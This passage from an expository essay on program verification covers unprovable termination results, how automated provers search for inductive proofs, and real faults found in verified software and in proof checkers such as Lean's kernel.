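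Unlike check, interpreters are programs that people write for practical use. System T, which Gödel published in 1958, is in effect a small programming language with numbers, functions and a restricted form of recursion. All its programs halt, and they compute exactly the functions that Peano arithmetic can prove total. Suppose Peano arithmetic could prove that an interpreter for System T always halts. It could then prove the same of a program that runs the n-th System T program on n and adds 1 to the result. Some System T program, number k, would therefore compute this function, and its result on k would be one more than itself, which is impossible. So Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the interpreter always halts. A similar limit can apply to proof checkers if their specification includes the consistency of the logic they check.

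There are further exceptions in mathematics. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a variant of Ramsey's theorem in combinatorics that is true but unprovable in Peano arithmetic. Kirby and Paris added a game in which Hercules fights a hydra, represented by a tree. At stage n he cuts off a head, and the hydra usually grows n copies of part of what remains. Hercules always wins, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that he wins with every computable strategy. Carlucci and colleagues found similar sequences of braids with three strands. A typical step t removes one crossing and adds t new ones. The strands always end up untangled, but IΣ₁ cannot prove this.

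Logicians constructed these examples on purpose, and they found the first more than forty years after Gödel's theorems of 1931. This delay is weak evidence that such statements are rare if few people were looking for them, and Rathjen asks whether the search was really a central problem before the late 1970s.

The prediction is plausible for programs that sort, search or translate data, because these programs usually have small measures. It is unreliable for programs that run every program of a rich language or that reason about proofs. For some other programs, such as the 3n + 1 program, nobody knows whether they always halt or, if they do, whether Peano arithmetic can prove it.

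### Stronger theories

A stronger theory can prove that more programs halt, but some halting programs always remain unproved. This is true of any theory whose proofs a computer can list and whose proofs of termination are all correct. A program can take a number k, find the k-th program that the theory proves to halt on every number, run it on k, and add 1 to the result. This program always halts, but the theory cannot prove it, for the same reason that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the interpreter for System T always halts. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) describes a function obtained in the same way, by diagonalising over a sequence of functions that Peano arithmetic can prove total.

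There are also more natural examples for strong theories. *Predicatively unprovable termination of the Ackermannian Goodstein process* (2019) uses Ackermann's function to write the numbers in a Goodstein-like sequence. These sequences end too, but proving this requires more than predicative mathematics, which, roughly speaking, avoids defining an object by reference to a collection that contains it.

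For Peano arithmetic, the missing principle is induction up to ε₀. Gerhard Gentzen used it in 1936 to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. In a later version of the argument, he assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof and gave a procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction into another with a lower ordinal. Repeating the procedure would produce an infinite descending chain of ordinals, which induction up to ε₀ rules out. The principle that shows that `good` always halts therefore also shows that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic never ends.

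As Rathjen recounts, the manuscript that Goodstein submitted in 1942 claimed that his theorem was unprovable in number theory. The theorem covered sequences in which the base rises in any way, and Paul Bernays, who refereed the paper, pointed out that this cannot be stated in the formal theory. Goodstein removed the claim. If he had considered only bases that rise according to a primitive recursive function, the theorem's unprovability would have followed from Gentzen's work and Gödel's theorem.

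For this restricted version, *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) states that, provably in Peano arithmetic, all such sequences end if and only if Peano arithmetic is 1-consistent, meaning that every existential statement it proves is true. "This program halts on this input" is an existential statement, so believing that these sequences end amounts to believing that a program halts on an input whenever Peano arithmetic proves that it does. Freund (2015), in *A Uniform Characterization of Σ₁-Reflection over the Fragments of Peano Arithmetic*, proves a similar result for the weaker theories from IΣ₂ upwards. For each of them, the truth of its existential theorems is equivalent to the claim that one particular fast-growing function always has a value.

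One can add induction up to ε₀ as an axiom schema. Cartwright and McCarthy presumed that the extended theory would prove their axioms for Lisp consistent, and noted that proving the extended theory consistent would require induction up to a still higher ordinal, and so on. Each new theory proves more programs correct, but it contains the old theory, so anyone who doubts the old one has at least as much reason to doubt the new one. A theory's proof of its own consistency would not remove the doubt, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. At some point one has to accept axioms because they seem true of finite data, as most people do with induction on lists.

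## How machines search for inductive proofs

A computer can easily check a finished inductive proof, but finding one is much harder. As earlier sections showed, no prover can prove every truth about ordinary lists and numbers. In practice, though, provers usually fail because the induction schema stands for infinitely many axioms and they have to pick a useful one. A prover must choose the variable, the form of induction and the property P, and often find a lemma first.

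In pure first-order logic, lemmas only save work. Any proof can do without them, although it may become exponentially longer. With induction, as *E-Generalization Using Grammars* (2014) points out, a lemma may be unavoidable. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?*, give the example of multiplication:

```
0 × y    = 0
S(x) × y = (x × y) + y
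```

To prove that x × y = y × x by induction on x, we start the step with S(x) × y, which is (x × y) + y. By the induction hypothesis this is (y × x) + y, and we need it to equal y × S(x). The definition does not help, because it takes apart only the first number. The missing lemma is y × S(x) = (y × x) + y. This lemma needs its own induction, on y, and the step of that induction requires another fact:

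```
((y × x) + y) + S(x) = ((y × x) + x) + S(y)
```

Replacing y × x with a new variable t turns this into a statement about addition alone. The solver cvc5 can prove that statement directly, but it could not prove the first lemma in 20 minutes.

A prover cannot rely on finding the right induction formula P among the parts of the theorem, because P is in general more complex than the theorem itself (Hetzl and Vierling, 2021, *Unprovability results for clause set cycles*). There is even a sequence of theorems without quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists") whose proofs need induction on formulas with more and more alternations of the two.

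### Taking the induction from the program

Boyer and Moore's prover uses the recursion in a program to choose the induction. Given a conjecture, it tries the following techniques, roughly in this order:

1. Simplify the conjecture with definitions, axioms and theorems already proved.
2. Replace awkward expressions with easier ones. For example, writing i as k + j turns i − j into k.
3. If an equation is among the hypotheses, use it to rewrite part of the conclusion, then discard it.
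4. Generalise, for instance by replacing a repeated expression with a new variable.
5. Choose an induction, and start again at step 1 with each of its cases.

The first example in Boyer and Moore's book is the associativity of append:

```
append(append(a, b), c) = append(a, append(b, c))
```

Nothing is known about a, b and c, so simplification has no effect and the prover tries induction. Since append takes apart its first list, every call whose first list is a variable suggests induction on that variable. The calls append(a, b) and append(a, append(b, c)) suggest a, and append(b, c) suggests b. The prover rejects b because b is also the second list in append(a, b), where append never takes it apart. Induction on b would leave an expression there that the induction hypothesis does not match. The variable a is never a second list, so the prover chooses it.

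In the base case, a is empty and both sides are append(b, c). In the induction step, a is Cons(h, t), and the prover unfolds append wherever it can:

```
append(append(Cons(h, t), b), c) = append(Cons(h, t), append(b, c))
append(Cons(h, append(t, b)), c) = Cons(h, append(t, append(b, c)))
Cons(h, append(append(t, b), c)) = Cons(h, append(t, append(b, c)))
```

By injectivity, we only need to show that the two tails in the last line are equal, which is the induction hypothesis. The induction is sound because append's measure, the length of its first list, decreases at each recursive call.

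This proof needs no generalisation, but the earlier theorem that reverse(reverse(u)) = u does. Its induction step got stuck at this point:

```
hypothesis   reverse(reverse(t)) = t
goal         reverse(append(reverse(t), [a])) = Cons(a, t)
```

Technique 3 rewrites the t on the right of the goal as reverse(reverse(t)) and discards the hypothesis. Technique 4 then replaces reverse(t) with v on both sides. The result is reverse(append(v, [a])) = Cons(a, reverse(v)), which is the missing lemma. Both techniques can turn a true statement into a false one, so a later prover, Zeno, searches for counterexamples before it uses a generalisation.

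The prover also depended on its users to choose intermediate theorems. Boyer and Moore tested it on a standard sequence of about 400 definitions and theorems, which leads from simple facts about lists and numbers to the unique factorisation of numbers into primes. The prover kept each theorem as a lemma and would have failed on many of the later ones without the earlier ones. Boyer and Moore compared it to a reasonably good mathematics student, who could not get from the axioms to prime factorisation alone but could with a well-chosen list of intermediate theorems. They insisted that the prover prove every lemma because they had seen other researchers "verify" programs by assuming lemmas that turned out to be false.

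### Rippling

In the induction step for append, the goal differs from the hypothesis only by the extra Cons(h, …). If we delete every occurrence of this Cons from any of the three lines, we get the hypothesis. From line to line, the Cons moves outwards until it surrounds each side.

Alan Bundy and colleagues turned this observation into a search method called rippling, which they described in 1993. The prover marks the parts of the goal that are not in the hypothesis. It then allows only rewriting steps that leave the unmarked part unchanged and move the marked parts outwards, or towards a variable that the hypothesis leaves free. This rules out most of the steps ordinary rewriting would try and guarantees that the rewriting stops, even if the prover may use an equation in either direction.

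A prover can use a blocked proof attempt to work out the form of the missing lemma. In the proof about double reversal, the marked part is the append in reverse(append(reverse(t), [a])), and no equation moves it out of the outer reverse. The prover therefore needs an equation with reverse(append(v, [a])) on the left and reverse(v) inside a larger term on the right, which is the form of the lemma.

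### Induction inside general-purpose provers

Boyer and Moore designed their prover around induction. More recent work adds induction to provers built for other kinds of reasoning. One is the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, an automatic prover that tools such as Liquid Haskell use. As in the unfolding procedure described earlier, a proof of P(u) for every list u starts by assuming that P(k) is false for some list k.

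The solver cvc5 can strengthen this assumption by taking k to be a smallest counterexample. If k is Cons(h, t), then P(t) must be true. This has the same effect as list induction. For lemmas, cvc5 enumerates equations in order of size, discards those that its heuristics show to be false or useless, and tries to prove the rest. This finds short lemmas but often misses more complicated ones.

Some verification tools leave the induction to the user. *An End-to-End Theory for Compositional Symbolic Execution* (2026) describes a method in which every lemma comes with an inductive proof and a measure, and the tool checks the proof before the solver may use the lemma.

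Vampire, unlike these provers, works by saturation. It negates the conjecture, converts it and the axioms into clauses (lists of alternatives, at least one of which must be true), and derives new clauses until it reaches a contradiction. *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) shows how induction fits into this search. Its example is that the sum of two joined lists of real numbers equals the sum of the first plus the sum of the second.

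The negated conjecture says that there are lists p and q for which this fails. Let L(u) be the equation sum(append(u, q)) = sum(u) + sum(q), so that L(p) is false. Vampire recognises a negated claim about a list and generates the induction axiom for L. The conclusion of this axiom, that L(u) holds for every u, contradicts the falsity of L(p), so one of the premises must fail. Either L(Nil) is false, or there are x and t for which L(t) is true and L(Cons(x, t)) is false. As clauses, these possibilities are:

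```
L(Nil) is false, or L(t) is true
L(Nil) is false, or L(Cons(x, t)) is false
```

Rewriting with the definitions shows that L(Nil) is true, so the remaining case is that L(t) is true and L(Cons(x, t)) is false. But each side of L(Cons(x, t)) is the corresponding side of L(t) plus x, which is a contradiction. Vampire finds this proof immediately.

Vampire generates induction axioms as ordinary steps in its search, so it can try hundreds of thousands of them in one run. It can use the list schema, induction over a range of integers, or an induction taken from a recursive definition, as Boyer and Moore did. It can also generalise an equation by replacing some occurrences of a variable with a new variable. For example, when addition is defined by recursion on its second argument, direct induction on x fails to prove x + (x + x) = (x + x) + x, because the induction step also changes the first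 arguments, which the definition cannot simplify. Replacing only the last x on each side gives x + (x + y) = (x + x) + y, which is easy to prove by induction on y. Replacing only the first x on the left gives y + (x + x) = (x + x) + x, which is false.

A prover can also find lemmas by rewriting equations in ways that an ordinary saturation prover would not allow. *Rewriting and Inductive Reasoning* (2024) reports that this solved 45 inductive problems that the standard method had not. With such additions, Vampire now has about 200 inference rules, and a mistake in any of them could produce a false proof. *Lean on Vampire Proofs* (2026) therefore translates steps that use a core set of these rules into theorems that Lean checks.

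### How much they can prove

Feng and colleagues tested the provers on 706 problems about lists, trees and numbers, with 20 minutes for each. Vampire solved 343 and cvc5 solved 293. Part of the difference came from the input format. On one set of 156 problems, Vampire solved 122 and cvc5 solved 34. On another set of 141, cvc5 solved 34 and Vampire solved 3, but 119 of those problems used symbols that Vampire does not support.

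Extra time made almost no difference. Between the sixth minute and the twentieth, Vampire solved six more problems and cvc5 solved no more. Better lemmas helped much more. When a language model suggested lemmas and cvc5 had to prove them, the total rose to 525, or 552 with a stronger model. Of the 78 successful proofs that *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) analyses, 69 needed at least one extra lemma.

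Other methods avoid choosing an induction formula in advance. In a cyclic proof, a goal may refer back to an earlier goal, provided that some value keeps falling along every endless path round the cycles, much as in the size-change principle. *CycleQ* (2021) describes a prover that uses only equations already in the proof as lemmas. The prover solved 61 per cent of the relevant problems in a standard collection. It proved one fact about removing the last item of a list in about 40 milliseconds, whereas HipSpec, which generates lemmas by enumeration, stopped without a proof after about 40 seconds and 22 lemmas.

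Another method is to replace the data with integers. *Automated Catamorphism Synthesis for Solving Constrained Horn Clauses over Algebraic Data* (Katsura, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) considers addition on numbers built from 0 and S, and the claim that m + n is never less than m. Z3's Spacer, a leading solver for problems of this form, fails on this example. If we map each number to its size as an ordinary integer, the relation "size of m plus size of n equals size of the result" holds for every call to addition, and integer solvers find it immediately.

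The hard part is then finding a suitable map from data to integers. A list might be mapped to its length, its sum or both. Katsura and colleagues' tool, Catalia, finds the map by trial and correction. A map that sends every number to 0 would send 0 and S(n) to the same integer, so the integer version of the problem would have a counterexample that the original does not. Catalia uses such false counterexamples to construct a better map. Catalia was a core part of the tool that won the category for such data in a 2025 solver competition.

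### Theorems out of reach

A failed run does not show whether the prover needed more time or a stronger form of induction. Stefan Hetzl and Jannik Vierling answer this question for several methods by working out which induction axioms each method can use. In *Induction and Skolemization in saturation theorem proving* (2021), they study two induction rules, published in 2019 and 2020, for saturation provers, and prove that a prover with these rules cannot show, however long it runs, that x + x = y + y implies x = y, or that an odd number is never even.

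The rules do induction only on single equations and inequations. Hetzl and Vierling show that even induction on every quantifier-free formula (one without "for all" or "there exists") would not be enough. They rely on a 1958 result by Joseph Shoenfield, which an unintended model can illustrate. The model contains the ordinary numbers and all triples (a, b, c) in which a is a positive whole number, b is any integer and c is 0 or 1. The ordinary number n is written as (0, n, 0). Addition works on each component separately, with 1 + 1 = 0 in the last one, and S adds 1 to the middle one. In this model, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) are different, but doubling either gives (2, 0, 0).

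Quantifier-free induction still holds in this universe. If every variable except x has a fixed value, an equation built from S and + is true for every x, for no x, or for at most two. A quantifier-free formula combines finitely many such equations, so it is either true for only finitely many x or false for only finitely many. Suppose the formula is true for 0, and true for S(x) whenever it is true for x. It is then true for all the ordinary numbers, so it can be false for only finitely many x. But if it were false for some triple, it would also be false for the triple before it, and so on, which would make it false for infinitely many x. The formula is therefore true for every x.

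One "for every" inside the induction formula is enough to prove the theorem. Let P(x) be "for every y, if x + x = y + y then x = y". P(0) holds because y + y is 0 only when y is 0. For the step, suppose S(x) + S(x) = y + y. Then y is not 0, so it is S(z) for some z, and removing two uses of S from each side gives x + x = z + z. The hypothesis covers every y, including z, so x = z and S(x) = y. A prover that has fixed y at the start cannot apply the hypothesis to z, which is the same obstacle as in the earlier accumulator proof.

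Hetzl and Vierling (2023), in *Quantifier-free induction for lists*, show that quantifier-free induction cannot prove that append(u, w) = append(v, w) implies u = v. Their models contain lists whose lengths are infinite ordinals, and since 1 + ω and 2 + ω are both ω, one cannot cancel the ω. Induction that adds any fixed number of items at a time cannot prove the implication either.

They also prove that induction in steps of m + 1 items is stronger than induction in steps of m items for quantifier-free formulas about lists, although for numbers the step size makes no difference. The earlier program alt, which takes two items at a time, suggests why. For numbers, induction on P(n) in steps of two can be replaced by induction on "P(n) and P(S(n))" in steps of one. The corresponding formula for lists is "P(t), and P(Cons(a, t)) for every a", which has a quantifier.

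Some provers look instead for a cycle in the clauses they derive. If a set of clauses about S(n) implies the same clauses about n, and the clauses about 0 are contradictory, then no number can satisfy them, because that would create an infinite descent. *Clause Set Cycles and Induction* (2019) shows that this method cannot prove anything that needs induction on formulas with two or more alternations of quantifiers. *Unprovability results for clause set cycles* gives examples that quantifier-free induction can prove but this method cannot.

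These theorems apply to the methods as published, not to rules that developers have added since. Hetzl and Vierling let their idealised provers use any induction of the permitted kind. A real saturation prover tries only those based on its current clauses, so it may also fail on much easier statements.

### Automatic proofs about Prolog programs

In January 2026, Mesnard and colleagues published a test of how far such provers can replace manual proofs about programs. They used eleven libraries of Prolog programs that came with Stärk's prover LPTP, and the properties that people had already proved by hand. For each property, their compiler wrote a file in a standard first-order format. The file contained the axioms for success, failure and termination, the data axioms (except for acyclicity), and all earlier properties as lemmas. Where the property had a suitable form, the compiler also added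 one induction axiom for it. The provers therefore did not have to search for an induction.

Vampire and another saturation prover, E, then tried each file on a laptop. Within a minute, at least one of them had proved the following shares:

| Library | Properties | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Ackermann's function | 3 | 33% |
| Greatest common divisor | 11 | 45% |
| Sorting | 42 | 76% |
| Tautology checker | 43 | 84% |
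| Permutations | 42 | 86% |
| Integers | 67 | 91% |
| Natural numbers | 91 | 97% |
| Lists | 84 | 99% |
| Merge sort | 24 | 100% |
| Reverse | 25 | 100% |
| Sublists | 31 | 100% |

Mesnard and colleagues give an average of about 83 per cent, the mean of the eleven rates. The share of all 463 properties is higher, at about 91 per cent, because the larger libraries did better. With only one second per property, the mean was 76 per cent.

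The two lowest rates are due to limits of the translation rather than the provers. The proof that Ackermann's function always halts uses one induction inside another, but the compiler supplies only one induction axiom. Two of the three properties in the Ackermann library need the second induction. The library for greatest common divisors defines two relations that call each other, and the compiler does not handle such mutual recursion. Vampire's own induction rules might have helped, but Mesnard and colleagues used neither prover's advanced features.

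They also warn that Stärk's skill in dividing proofs into manageable lemmas certainly contributed to the success rate. For example, Vampire proved the commutativity of addition in a fraction of a second, but with two earlier properties available as lemmas, one of which had taken about a minute to prove. A programmer with a new program has no such list of lemmas.

Before this automation, the user had to guide nearly all of the proof, because LPTP could fill only small gaps of about ten steps. The 635-line program mentioned earlier was a parser for standard Prolog, and its proof took 13,128 lines. One of the theorems was that writing out a parse tree and reading it back gives the same tree. A program for inserting items into balanced trees took 137 lines with its specification, and its proof took 2,903. In both cases, the proof was about twenty times as long as the program and specification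 together. Stärk estimated that a skilled user could produce more than 1,000 lines of proof in a day, so the parser's proof would have taken up to two weeks. LPTP checked the whole proof in 99 seconds.

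## From the proved program to the running one

A theorem about append is true in every model of the axioms. It therefore applies to a real computer if the computer's lists, numbers and function calls satisfy those axioms, which the proof assumes. A system's trusted base consists of the parts that must be correct for the theorem to hold when the program runs. For a typical verified program, these include the proof checker, the compiler, the operating system, the processor and the runtime system, which is the code that supplies memory, input and output during execution. People have found mistakes in all of these, as well as in specifications and in the unverified code around verified programs.

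### Binary search and the largest integer

Binary search looks for a number k in a sorted array a by repeatedly checking the middle item:

```
find(low, high) = if low > high then None
                  else if a[m] < k then find(m + 1, high)
                  else if a[m] > k then find(low, m − 1)
                  else m

where m is (low + high)/2, rounded down
```

The correctness proof uses the lemma that if low ≤ high, then low ≤ m ≤ high, which holds because low + high lies between 2 × low and 2 × high. The program therefore never reads outside the array, and the number of positions left to search falls at each call. Since the array is sorted, k cannot be in the part the program discards, so induction on the number of positions left proves total correctness.

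Jon Bentley proved a version of this program correct in his book *Programming Pearls* and tested it. Two decades later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that it fails on very large arrays. Bloch's own version, in the standard Java library, had contained the same mistake for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

Java's ordinary integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. If a sum is too large, the machine subtracts 2³², or 4,294,967,296, from it. Suppose the array has two billion items and k is the last one:

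```
          low             high            low + high       m
call 1    0               1,999,999,999   1,999,999,999    999,999,999
call 2    1,000,000,000   1,999,999,999   −1,294,967,297   −647,483,648
```

The true sum in the second call is 2,999,999,999. Java stops with an error because the array has no position −647,483,648, and a C program may do anything. The smallest array that can fail has 2³⁰ + 1 items, one more than the threshold Bloch gives. With 2³⁰ items, low + high is at most 2³¹ − 2, which fits. A search for the last of 2³⁰ + 1 items ends with low and high both equal to 2³⁰, and their sum is one too large to fit.

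The proof is valid and the specification is the intended one, but the axioms do not describe the machine's addition, which can violate "if low ≤ high, then 2 × low ≤ low + high". No finite universe can satisfy the axioms for natural numbers. Different numbers have different successors, so in a finite universe every number would be the successor of something, including 0, which the axioms forbid. Machine integers are therefore not a model of the axioms, and a theorem can be false of them. This makes them more dangerous than the nonstandard models discussed earlier, in which every theorem is still true.

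One repair is to compute the midpoint as low + (high − low)/2, which never produces a number above high. Another, in Java, is to halve the sum with an operation that treats the sum's 32 bits as a number between 0 and 2³² − 1. This recovers 2,999,999,999 in the example and gives the correct midpoint, 1,499,999,999. Bloch's first repair for C had to be corrected in 2008 because it added two signed numbers, and the C standard leaves the result undefined if the sum overflows.

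Verifiers can avoid the problem by using axioms for the machine's own arithmetic. Erkok's *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch* uses an automatic solver to check the faulty midpoint formula on 32-bit integers, and finds that the addition can overflow. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate functions from CPython, the standard Python implementation, into Lean. Where the C code uses unsigned integers, the Lean version uses arithmetic that wraps round at 2⁶⁴. Trying to prove facts about these functions led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

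### Storage and time

The proof that append halts covers lists of any length. But each call of append can put its own item in front only after the next call returns, so for a list of a million items the machine must store a million unfinished calls. It stores them in an area of memory called the stack, which usually has a fixed limit. If each call takes up 48 bytes, a stack of eight megabytes, a common default on Linux, has room for fewer than 175,000 calls. The program then stops with an error on the million-item list, even though the proof guarantees an answer.

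A different program avoids this by using the fast reversal program from earlier:

```
append2(u, v) = rev(rev(u, Nil), v)
```

The function rev does nothing after its recursive call returns, so a good compiler can reuse the same space for every call. The right side equals append(reverse(reverse(u)), v) by the earlier theorem that rev(u, v) = append(reverse(u), v), and this simplifies to append(u, v). The two programs therefore compute the same function, so every theorem about the values of one is true of the other, although only one exhausts the stack.

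Running time is also a property of the computation, not of the function it computes. Suppose a program checks a password of eight lower-case letters and stops at the first wrong one. An attacker who can measure its running time can find the letters one at a time in at most 208 guesses, instead of trying up to 26⁸ (about 209 billion) passwords. A slower program that always compares all eight letters computes the same function without this weakness.

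Cartwright and McCarthy recover some of these costs with what they call derived programs, which follow the recursion of the original program but return a count. The earlier program conses is one example. Another gives the maximum depth of recursion of the 91-function:

```
depth(x) = if x > 100 then 1
           else 1 + max(depth(x + 11), depth(f91(x + 11)))
```

For x from 90 to 100, depth(x) is 102 − x. Below 90, it rises by one each time x falls by 11, so depth(0) is 20. The measure used in the termination proof, 101 − x, shows only that calls nest at most 101 deep inside f91(0).

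Derived programs that count recursive calls can also settle termination. The equation of the earlier program f(x) = f(x) does not show that f never returns a value. But the program that counts its calls is:

```
calls(x) = 1 + calls(x)
```

This is the equation of Runaway, and ⊥ is its only solution. A count has a value exactly when the original program halts, so the theory can prove without the minimization schema that f never halts.

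Some facts about a program's calls and storage cannot be proved from its equation alone, because they depend on details the equation omits. The number of calls may depend on whether the machine computes arguments before it needs them, so Cartwright and McCarthy give a separate counting program for the call-by-name version of morris. Its extra arguments record the number of calls needed to compute the ordinary ones. Storage also depends on how much space the compiler gives each call, whether it reuses that space, and when the runtime system reclaims lists the program no longer needs.

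### Programs that should not halt

A web server should run until someone switches it off. In a theory with ⊥, a correct server and an endless loop that does nothing both have the value ⊥, because neither returns a result. Total correctness is therefore the wrong standard for a server as a whole.

A proof of termination and correctness can still apply to each step of a server's run. Suppose a function step(state, request) returns a new state and a reply. One can prove that whenever the state satisfies some invariant, step halts with a correct reply and a new state that also satisfies the invariant. If the initial state satisfies the invariant, induction on the number of requests then covers every finite part of the run.

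In 1977, Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of property for such systems. A safety property, such as "no reply is ever wrong", excludes bad events. A server that never replies satisfies this property, just as a program that never halts is partially correct for every specification. A liveness property, such as "every request eventually gets a reply", requires something to happen. Proofs of liveness often use a measure, such as the number of requests still ahead in the queue.

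Concurrent programs raise a further difficulty, because the result may depend on timing. Suppose two programs each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0. Each reads the counter, adds 1 to the value it read, and writes the result back. If both read before either writes, both write 1 and one of the additions is lost. The two reads and two writes can happen in six possible orders, and only two of them leave the counter at 2. Each program is correct when it runs alone, but no equation of the form f(x) = y describes what they do together.

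Specifications for concurrent programs therefore restrict the possible orders of events. A standard condition is linearizability, which Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing introduced in 1990. It requires each operation to appear to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end. The proofs again use induction on steps, but the induction hypothesis must hold after every step of every program, in any order.

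### Faults in and around verified software

Xuejun Yang and colleagues published the best-known test of a verified program in 2011. They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If two versions of a program gave different outputs, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years, they reported more than 325 bugs. They also tested CompCert, a C compiler whose main stages Xavier Leroy and colleagues had proved correct in Coq. In six years of processor time, they found no wrong results from its verified optimisation stages, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in the corresponding stages.

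They did find faults elsewhere in CompCert. Some were in the front end, the stage that reads C, which was only partly verified. Another was in the formal description of the target processor. For programs that needed a lot of stack space, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field can't hold a number below −32,768. The description omitted this limit, so the proof allowed the instruction. As in binary search, the proof was valid but an axiom about the machine was false. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, detected the error.

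In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs. None was in the verified protocols, which are the hardest part of such systems to get right by testing. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the protocols to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. In Verdi, a leading server could run out of stack space when it had to bring another server up to date. In IronFleet, a tool could report that verification had succeeded when the prover had crashed. This fault in the trusted base could leave a program with no proof.

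The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, proved that its C code meets its specification, and they publish a list of what the proof assumes. The hardware must behave as its manuals describe. Some short pieces of assembly code, the startup code and the code that manages the processor's caches must be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must be trustworthy or switched off. The first version of the proof, in 2009, also assumed a correct C compiler. In 2013, the team removed that assumption for one type of processor by proving that the compiled machine code matches the C code. Their proofs about secrecy still do not cover leaks through timing, like the one in the password example.

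A test from 2026 had results much like Yang's. A group of AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data, for any data under a gigabyte. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had another AI agent attack the library with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the library's Lean code, but it did find two faults:

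- The runtime system of Lean reserves 24 bytes more than the n bytes that a program requests. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then allows the program to read far more data into them. This is the binary-search mistake again, now in the trusted base, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.
- A ZIP file of 156 bytes could claim to contain several exabytes, and lean-zip crashed trying to reserve that much memory. The fault was in the code that reads ZIP files, about which nobody had proved anything.

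Sometimes the specification itself is wrong. The libcrux library implements ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging secret keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* explains that the library is only partly verified and that its documentation lists what has been proved for each part. Cryspen also stated that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. Symbolic Software (2026) replied that it had found three, two of them in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) argues more generally that such libraries give false assurance.

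Even a tiny program can have a doubtful specification. Leftpad adds characters to the left of a text until it has a given length, and a public project collects versions that people have proved correct. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses an article arguing that most of these versions have bugs. The difficulty is that "length" can mean different things. A computer may store é as two characters, an e and a separate accent, but show it in one place on the screen. A program that counts stored characters then adds one space too few, so the text does not line up even though the program meets its specification.

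### Faults in proof checkers

A mistake in a proof checker can affect every theorem it has accepted. Users and developers have found about one critical bug a year in Coq. Most modern provers limit this danger by accepting a theorem only if a small program, called the kernel, has checked each step of its proof. The rest of the prover can then contain mistakes without causing it to accept a false theorem.

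In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independently written checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a mistake in how the kernel handles data definitions. Some data types are defined using another type, such as a tree whose nodes contain lists of trees. The kernel constructs an auxiliary type to handle these, but it failed to check arguments that disappeared during the construction. A proof could therefore use a meaningless expression as one of those arguments and derive a contradiction. The fault was in the program that implements Lean's theory, and the theory itself was sound. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report that reduced the problem to a short proof of a contradiction.

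Nanoda did check those arguments. The version that accepted the proof had a separate bug, which its developer had fixed a week before the report about Lean's kernel. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Two independently written checkers protect well against accidents, because the same proof is unlikely to run into a different mistake in each. They protect less well against someone looking for an invalid proof that both will accept.

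*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) instead argued that Lean's kernel does too much. In provers such as HOL Light, the kernel contains only a few logical rules. These provers build recursive data and functions from those rules by ordinary proofs, much like the earlier argument that combined partial solutions into one function. A mistake in such a construction makes a proof fail instead of letting the kernel accept a false theorem. Paulson also doubted the value of independent checkers, saying he knew of no case of one catching an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI search at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

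Users can also enlarge the trusted base without noticing. Lean normally evaluates expressions with its kernel, but an option called native_decide runs compiled code instead, which is much faster. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. If the starting position was enormous, the function's definition gave the empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Users could evaluate the same expression both ways to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and then derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was working correctly, but it had accepted an extra, false axiom that the compiled code gives the right answer. Lean lists this axiom when users ask what a theorem depends on.

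Such faults have rarely ruined honest work. In an older mailing-list discussion with Schmalz and others, Paulson said he had never seen a prover bug ruin such work, but had often seen the damage done by "unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties". The cases above mostly fit his experience. The two false proofs in Lean were demonstrations, whereas the mistakes in binary search, Verdi and lean-zip could affect ordinary users.

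### Verified compilers and checkers

One way to shrink the trusted base is to prove more of it correct. For a compiler, the basic proof is an induction on the program it translates. Take expressions made from numbers and sums, and a machine that keeps its intermediate results in a list s:

```
value(Num(n))    = n
value(Sum(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b)

code(Num(n))     = [Push(n)]
code(Sum(a, b))  = append(code(a), append(code(b), [Plus]))

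run(Nil, s)                            = s
run(Cons(Push(n), p), s)               = run(p, Cons(n, s))
run(Cons(Plus, p), Cons(y, Cons(x, s))) = run(p, Cons(x + y, s))
```

The theorem is that running the code for e adds the value of e to the front of s, whatever instructions p come afterwards:

```
run(append(code(e), p), s) = run(p, Cons(value(e), s))     for all p and s
```

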